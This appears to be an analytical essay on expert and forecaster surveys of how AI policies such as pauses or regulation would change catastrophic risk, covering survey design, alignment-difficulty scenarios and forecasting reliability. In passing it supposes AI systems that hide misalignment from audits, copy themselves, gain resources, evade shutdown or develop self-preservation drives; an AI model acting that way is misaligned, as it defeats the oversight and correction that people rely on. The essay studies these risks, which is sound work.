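If a future survey asks how a pause would change the risk, the median answer could be close to zero for very different reasons. Here are three invented panels of 20 people, with changes in risk given in percentage points.

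| | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | All 20 say no change | 0 | 0 |
| Panel 2 | Nine say −4, two say 0, nine say +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel 3 | Nine say −4, two say 0, nine say +0.5 | 0 | −1.6 |

All three panels have a median estimate of no effect, so reporting only the medians would hide how much they disagree. Panel 1 thinks a pause would not change the risk, while almost everyone on Panel 2 thinks it would change the risk a great deal. The means differ between Panels 2 and 3 but are similar for Panels 1 and 2.

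Researchers should report the share of experts who expect a pause to lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it, along with the median change in each group. For Panel 3, they would report that 45% expect a lower risk (median change −4), 10% expect no change, and 45% expect a higher risk (median change +0.5). They need to calculate these figures from each person's own pair of estimates, because a panel's medians with and without the pause don't show whose estimate rose and whose fell. They should also decide in advance how small a change counts as no change. The nuclear study by Williams and colleagues set a useful precedent by reporting how many experts expected a policy to backfire.

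An individual answer of zero can hide the same conflict. A respondent may be sure that a pause would do nothing, or may think it equally likely to lower the risk by 4 points or raise it by 4. Asking how likely a pause is to raise the risk would distinguish these two views.

Asking for *h*, *s* and *b* separately, for a pause of stated scope and length, would help even more. Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. If two camps roughly agreed on *s* and *b* but disagreed on *h*, a successful trial of chip monitoring might bring their estimates closer. It would not reassure anyone who, like Belrose, expects an enforced pause to end in tyranny.

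## How much depends on how hard alignment is?

The value of a pause, and of most other measures against loss of control, depends partly on how hard it is to align AI systems, meaning to make them reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Nobody knows how hard this is, but three cases cover most of the range:

- Easy: the methods that developers already use are enough, and developers will use them anyway because unreliable products sell badly.
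- Intermediate: alignment is possible, but only if developers work on it for years and hold back systems they can't yet control.
- Hard: no method that anyone could find in time works, however much developers spend.

A law that makes developers more careful reduces risk the most in the intermediate case, because the outcome then depends on how much effort and caution they put in. In the easy case there is little risk to remove, and in the hard case even careful developers fail, so the law helps only if it stops them from building the system at all.

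### An example with three cases

Suppose a worried respondent and an optimistic one consider the same hypothetical law. They agree about what it would do in each case and disagree only about how likely each case is.

| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| Relative reduction from the law | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Absolute reduction (points) | 0.1 | 12 | 4.5 |
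| Worried respondent's probability of the case | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Optimist's probability of the case | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Weighting the risks by these probabilities gives each respondent's overall estimate:

- Worried respondent: the baseline is 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 27.5%, and the law lowers it by about 4.6 points, or 17%.
- Optimist: the baseline is 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 30% + 0.01 × 90% = 4.5%, and the law lowers it by about 1.2 points, or 27%.

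The worried respondent expects a larger absolute reduction than the optimist but a smaller relative one. About two-thirds of the risk she estimates comes from the hard case, where the law barely helps, while 60% of the optimist's comes from the intermediate case. A survey that reported only relative reductions would make the optimist seem to have more faith in the law, although both expect it to have the same effect in each case.

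For the same reason, one panel's relative reduction may not hold for people who start from a different estimate of the risk. A reader who thinks the Delphi study's risks are ten times too high can't safely assume that its 44% reduction still applies, because the reader's lower estimate may come from a different mix of cases.

### Measures for the hard case

Suppose that a long international halt would do nothing in the easy case, cut the risk by 20% in the intermediate case, and cut it by half in the hard case. The worried respondent would expect the halt to lower the risk by 10.8 points, more than twice as much as the law. The optimist would expect a reduction of 1.0 points from the halt and 1.2 from the law. So the two respondents would rank the measures in opposite orders, even before considering the downsides of a halt.

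Measures that delay or prevent the most dangerous systems matter most if alignment is very hard, because better safety work on those systems would then fail. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that a world united around reducing catastrophic risk could go significantly further than the company policies in his post. It could enforce a long global pause that also limited the production of some computing hardware. He didn't expect governments to agree to this without much clearer evidence of danger.

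Knowing how hard alignment is before choosing a measure would help the worried respondent. She would pick the law in the easy and intermediate cases and the halt in the hard one, which would raise her expected reduction in risk from 10.8 to about 12.7 points. There would be only a one-in-five chance that she needed the halt. Mandatory tests could therefore be worth having even if they made no model safer, provided that they revealed the difficulty in time and governments acted on the results.

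A 2025 plan from Anthropic could produce some of this evidence. Its researchers would audit a model repeatedly during development and, if they found signs of misalignment, return to an earlier point in its fine-tuning and try again. This suits the intermediate case, where repeated attempts eventually work. If the attempts kept failing in the same ways, the researchers would change their plans and try to explain why alignment seemed intractable. But if a model hid its misalignment from the audits, alignment would look easier than it is.

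### Could regulation cut the risk tenfold?

Christiano's claim that a very good responsible scaling policy could cut the risk tenfold depends heavily on the hard case. If a policy removes only 5% of the risk in the hard case, it can't cut the total tenfold unless that case accounts for less than about 11% of the total. For the worried respondent, even a policy that removed all the risk in the other two cases would lower the total by only 38%.

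In the discussion under his post, Christiano accepted that more than 10% of the risk might come from worlds where developers need a qualitatively different approach to AI. But he thought strict policies would help there too, by making some kinds of technology impractical and pushing developers towards others. If alignment proved extremely difficult, he thought a very good policy would in effect require a much longer pause. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that, if the world understood the risk well enough, it could then hold off for many years, until other technologies or new institutions changed the situation.

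When a critic objected that alignment might be too hard, Christiano replied that high effort might be a thousand times greater than low effort in a world that had paused a $10 trillion industry over safety. The critic first thought that a thousandfold increase in effort would cut the risk by no more than about 5%, then decided that 20% seemed reasonable.

The critic also raised the estimate for strong regulation from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25, which means a relative risk reduction of 20% instead of 13%. The change came after someone replied that national and international policies can have very large effects, for example in regulating nuclear power and medicines. Even then, Christiano expected regulation to remove more than four times as much of the risk as the critic did.

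Christiano and the critic may not have had quite the same regime in mind. The international coordination Christiano described included export controls on countries that didn't join and precautions that depended on what a model could do. He thought this would take much less political will than a global moratorium. The critic had initially taken "very good" to mean better than about 95% of the policies people could realistically hope for.

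The tenfold cut also applies to only part of the risk. Christiano had elsewhere estimated a 15% chance that humanity would go wrong in some other way during a period of rapid technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. When a commenter asked about this, he said that a responsible scaling policy would not address such risks and that very few AI policies would. If the risk that the policy does address is 10%, and the two risks can be added, the policy would lower the total from 25% to 16%, a relative reduction of 36% instead of 90%.

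Kokotajlo estimated the risk with and without Plan A, and Greenblatt estimated it with strong international cooperation and with almost no effort. Like Christiano's, these estimates are single judgements. None of the three estimated how much of the difference in risk would remain if alignment were known to be easy or hard.

### Sceptics and worried experts in the same project

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated why such estimates differ so much. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded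 the project.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour.

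Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely it was and what the risk would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it didn't. The table gives the median for each group.

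| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Intergovernmental AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17% | 22.2% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| US rule that AI systems must be tested before deployment | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
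| Theoretical solution to alignment that experts accept | 2% | 23.8% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Declared war between major powers, lasting at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |

The first row is closer to an estimate of a pause's effect than LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid AI progress is. Among the concerned participants, the median risk was 12.75 points lower with a pause, a relative difference of 59%. Among the sceptics, it was 0.01 points lower, a relative difference of 10%.

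But Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most participants probably considered what a pause would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause, so the causal effect could be larger or smaller. The 59% is very rough because the groups were small and the pause question was one of the ten-minute ones.

The testing rule did not change the median participant's risk estimate in either group, although nearly everyone surveyed that spring about AGI labs' practices endorsed such tests. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing by 2030, so most of them already expected it.

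### What would change their minds, and what did

The questions most informative to each group had little in common. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk, whether technologies capable of killing everyone seemed likely to appear, and whether an AI system had swung an election on its own initiative. The concerned participants would learn most from whether leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, whether major powers went to war, and what the evaluators described in the last row of the table found.

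The question of what evaluators would find was also the one most likely to bring the groups closer together. In one typical pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. Learning the answer would narrow this gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried if evaluators found nothing by 2030.

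Beliefs moved little during the project. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%, so the two ranges still didn't overlap.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking more carefully about regulation and concluding that at least the US and EU were somewhat likely to adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. That 3-point drop is a rough estimate of how much expected regulation reduces the risk, although it combines the chance that governments act with the effect if they do.

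### How much risk is left for a policy to remove?

No one can expect a policy to remove more risk than they think there is. Someone at the sceptics' median could expect even a perfect policy to lower the risk of existential catastrophe by only 0.12 percentage points. Someone at the concerned group's median would expect a larger reduction, 0.2 points, from a policy that removed just 1% of the risk.

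Thinking that alignment is probably easy can't by itself explain the sceptics' median of 0.12%. In the three-case example, even someone certain of the easy case would put the risk at 1%, about eight times as high. To reach the sceptics' figure, a respondent has to expect a low risk even where alignment is hard. The sceptics argued that the risk is low because killing everyone is difficult, many things would have to go wrong before 2100, and people would notice dangers and respond. This fits their answers about a theoretical solution to alignment, which would leave their median unchanged but reduce the concerned group's to 2%.

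The 0.12-point limit applies only to measures beyond those the sceptics already expect. One of them thought AI experts underestimated the guardrails that society would put in place. Suppose a sceptic would put the risk at 1% if governments and companies did nothing. The precautions she expects then lower the risk by 0.88 points, so removing them could raise it by far more than any additional law could lower it.

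The limit also depends on the outcome. The groups were closer on less extreme harms and over longer periods, as the next table shows. "Severe harm" here means that AI causes extinction, halves the world's population, or lowers average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
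| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm within about 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

By the median sceptic's estimates, a law that halved the risk of severe harm by 2100 would lower that risk by 3.8 percentage points, more than 30 times the 0.12-point reduction from eliminating the risk of existential catastrophe. The sceptics may therefore have good reason to support AI regulation, although it could barely change their estimates of extinction risk. Even a 0.12% risk, if it were entirely a risk of extinction, would amount to almost 10 million expected deaths at today's population. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

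### Tools or agents?

A larger survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many AI researchers disagree about whether there is a difficult alignment problem at all. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements and gave no probabilities of catastrophe.

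Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On the first view, alignment is near the easy end of the range and a law on alignment work would remove little risk, though people who hold this view might still support rules against misuse.

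Respondents were especially divided over the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Overall, 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29, but there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

The clusters shared some views. While 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, so support for it extends well beyond people who consider alignment hard.

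The least concerned respondents also tended to know least about AI safety. About 63% of the whole sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with basic concepts like this one.

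Explaining the concepts might not change many estimates, though. People who study them may have been more worried to begin with. The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

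## How far can such estimates be trusted?

An estimate of how far a policy lowers the risk of catastrophe is much harder to check than a weather forecast, which can be compared with the weather the next day. Catastrophes are rare, and nobody can observe the same country over the same period both with and without the policy.

The median expert in the epidemic study expected safeguards to lower the risk in 2028 from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous skill. If AI does this, governments adopt the safeguards, and the annual risks stay constant, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be 96% with safeguards that work as expected and 88% with safeguards that do nothing. After such a decade, someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should be only 52% confident that the safeguards worked as expected.

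### The argument against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on forecasts of this kind. A government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting open-weight models, has to justify the limit to those who lose by it. A probability can't justify the limit unless the forecaster backs it up with past cases, a reliable theory or a personal record of accuracy.

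Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones happen, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable record or theory to draw on. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found almost no quantitative models, only the sort of speculation that a non-expert might offer about superintelligent machines.

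That leaves the forecaster's record, which they consider useless for very small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. The other does too, but never goes below 1%. The two forecasters are given different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The second forecaster's fault therefore affects only one forecast in a hundred, and even then it does very little harm to her record.

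If her lowest forecast is *ε*, the gap between their average scores is of order *ε²* under the logarithmic rule, a common way to score forecasts. Luck moves an average over *N* forecasts by about *√(0.1/N)*, so *N* has to be of order *1/ε⁴* to distinguish the gap from luck. If *ε* is 1%, this takes about a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

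These numbers are large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. With some effort, researchers could therefore identify people who exaggerate small risks in general. They still couldn't show that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events carries over to AI, which is the more serious part of the objection.

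Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of her range. The rule actually rewards her for reporting the average. If she considers risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally likely, she should report about 3.4%, more than 30 times her middle value. But 3.4% is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths, so a government doing that calculation has no reason to lower it.

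They still favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they accept forecasts of nearer, better-defined events, such as AI's effects on employment. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase existential risk.

### Are unstated estimates any better?

That last expectation is itself a forecast about a policy's effect on existential risk. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks how much restrictions would increase the risk. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that everyone who debates AI policy relies on beliefs about the future, and that words like "negligible" make those beliefs harder to examine. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases, their answers for the same phrase differed widely.

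One of her own examples shows the benefit of numbers, though not in the way she intended. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Readers couldn't have spotted the mistake if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

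Hickman also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Published commentary in December 2021 and early 2022 was contradictory about whether Russia would invade, while forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. This example supports forecasting, but it concerns a geopolitical event a few weeks away, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters have real skill at predicting such events.

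Hickman's position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it seems. She says that finding the events that would precede a catastrophe matters more than the exact spread of extinction estimates, and they don't object to forecasting as research. Hickman is right that people are still guessing when they leave out the number. But Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that writing the guess as 3% doesn't make it any better founded, and a policymaker who sees a percentage may assume that it came from data.

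### Is the difference more reliable than the two estimates?

Someone who is badly wrong about the danger of AI could still be right about how much a law would help, because the same mistake affects the estimates with and without the law. Suppose the errors in both estimates have a standard deviation of *σ* and a correlation of *ρ*. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of

*σ√(2(1 − ρ))*

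which is smaller than *σ* whenever *ρ* is above 0.5. If *σ* is 5 percentage points and *ρ* is 0.9, the difference is typically off by about 2.2 points. That would be good enough to assess a policy that removes 10 points of risk, but not one that removes a single point.

If a respondent's estimates are all wrong by the same factor, the error cancels in the relative reduction but not in the absolute one, as with the chain of steps that made every risk five times too low. An error that adds the same number of percentage points to every estimate cancels only in the absolute reduction. Suppose a law would lower the risk from 4% to 3%, and a respondent puts both figures 10 points too high, at 14% and 13%. The estimated absolute reduction is still correct, but the relative reduction is 7% instead of 25%. No study of AI policy can yet show which kind of mistake is more common.

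Mistakes about the policy don't cancel out, because they affect only one of the two estimates. For example, a respondent may overestimate how many companies will comply, or like the measure because she likes regulation in general.

The laboratory trial of novices is a rare case in which forecasters predicted the outcome under both conditions and then saw the results. According to Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was about 5 points too high for the group with only the internet and about 22 points too high for the group with AI. The forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 points, but the rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. The error in the difference was around 16 points, about three times the error in the baseline. These forecasts were about the effect of a technology rather than a law, but they show that an estimate of the difference between two conditions can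 have a larger error than the baseline estimate.

A survey can compare risk under two specified sets of laws, and companies can be doing safety work under both. Probabilities can therefore be useful for policy questions, despite an objection from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The reader argued that climate scientists can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, but that a world with advanced AI and no safety work makes little sense, since companies have to make their products controllable to sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

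### The record so far

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those were about AI benchmarks. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
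| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies, not just too cautious about others. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did.

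Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and such rules do well on those questions. Neither rule can estimate the effect of a new law, because that requires predicting whether the law will change the trend.

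Group medians beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. This is a reason to prefer a panel's median to one researcher's estimate, at least when the panellists' errors differ enough to offset one another.

The 2025 epidemic study also has a mixed record. OpenAI's o3 model matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test at least five years earlier than most of the study's participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also reached the study's second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Forecasters of the novice trial, by contrast, expected too much of AI. Together, these results suggest that people underestimate how fast AI improves on tests but overestimate how much the improvement helps a beginner in a laboratory, which affects the risk of an epidemic more directly.

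The troubleshooting test also allows a rough check on a conditional forecast. The median expert had put the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists by early 2026, five times the 0.3% baseline. After AI met that condition ahead of time, Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel, whose median forecast was still 0.3%, even though their definition covered more kinds of outbreak. The second panel may have underestimated the risk, or the first may have greatly overestimated what success on the test implied. In either case, people's answers about an imagined development were a poor guide to what similar people believed once it had happened, and every estimate of a future law's effect is also an answer about an imagined development.

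### Predicting interventions that researchers then tested

Behavioural scientists have tested experts' predictions about interventions more thoroughly. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes under 15 treatments. Some treatments offered payment and others used psychological encouragement.

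The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between treatments. It was also more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Accuracy did not vary with an expert's citations, academic rank or field. Experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments.

That exception matters for AI governance, because a government choosing between audits and licensing first needs to know how they rank. A companion paper, *What Motivates Effort* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), reports that a sizeable share of the experts expected effects that didn't appear. For example, some thought a very small payment would put people off and make them work less.

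Experts have done worse when the interventions resembled one another. In a 2021 "megastudy", a large experiment that tests many ideas at once, Katy Milkman and colleagues tried 54 four-week digital programmes to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Just under half of the programmes clearly worked, and outside judges failed to predict which would work best. The most effective programme offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. In a later megastudy of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, neither experts nor lay people predicted the most effective message, which told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them.

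The keyboard task may have been easier to forecast because its treatments differed more and because the experts first saw the results of three other treatments. Experts on AI policy have no such results to start from. They may know more about AI laws than the judges knew about gym-goers, but the judges' predictions failed even though they were about a simple outcome, gym visits, which researchers could count after four weeks.

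### How much the wording matters

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public and found that the format of a question could greatly change the answer. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples of probabilities. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second, so the largest absolute reduction in risk that any policy could achieve would differ by the same factor.

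In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but experts can be suggestible too. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%.

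Even experienced survey designers can misstate what they asked. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the previous five years.

The share of the panel an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the chance she gives rapid progress. Suppose she gives it a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best answer to the question is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question, so it is unclear whether the 23% measures the chance of rapid progress or the expected share of the panel.

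The institute corrected the text. It had chosen the indirect wording because it could score the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, its research director, added that the wording separates one stubborn respondent's view from the panel's. titotal replied that an answer of 50% could come from someone who is unsure about AI or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. He proposed asking for both the direct probability and the panel's likely verdict. Karger also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that this was fair.

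A survey about a law could run into the same trouble. Researchers can score answers to the question "What share of this panel will say in 2030 that the law reduced the risk?", but the correct answer depends on the panel's politics as well as the law's effect.

### Who answers, and what they gain from it

People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor think both kinds of self-selection raise the published figures. Among the domain experts in the 2022 tournament, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may explain some of the gap between the two groups' estimates, although people could also have joined the movement because they had studied the risks and found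 them serious. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for estimates of policy effects, such as those of the safeguards in the epidemic study.

The tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It is particularly useful for policy questions because it doesn't require anyone to observe the outcome, so researchers can score forecasts of what would happen both with the law and without it. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

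Reciprocal scoring assumes that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for AI. There is little evidence for extra effort to uncover, and the tournament's published medians are now obvious numbers to copy. If a panel is biased, reciprocal scoring also rewards members for sharing the bias.

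The rewards also seem to favour lower estimates. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Participants who were especially worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. But understanding the group is a different skill from understanding AI.

### Agreement among language models

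AI systems' estimates of existential risk agree most closely, but agreement is not a sign of accuracy. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered, in the same wording, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The question covered human extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

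| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0–70% |
| Language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5–15.8% |

The models also agreed on the cause, with 88% of answers naming loss of control over AI. Newer models' estimates were no higher than older models' but were closer together. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate.

Kauk warns that the models' judgements are not independent. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. When *n* equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as accurate as the average of *n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)* independent forecasts. For the 241 models, that is about two independent forecasts if *ρ* is 0.5, and little more than one if *ρ* is 0.9.

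More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern doesn't look like simple copying. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of what AI can do, or the models may just have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

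Human panels can converge for similar reasons. In Parry and colleagues' second survey, the forecasts of an outbreak were much closer together than in the first. If half of the panel had seen only the trial's results, and not one another's answers, comparing the two halves would have shown how much of the agreement came from the evidence.
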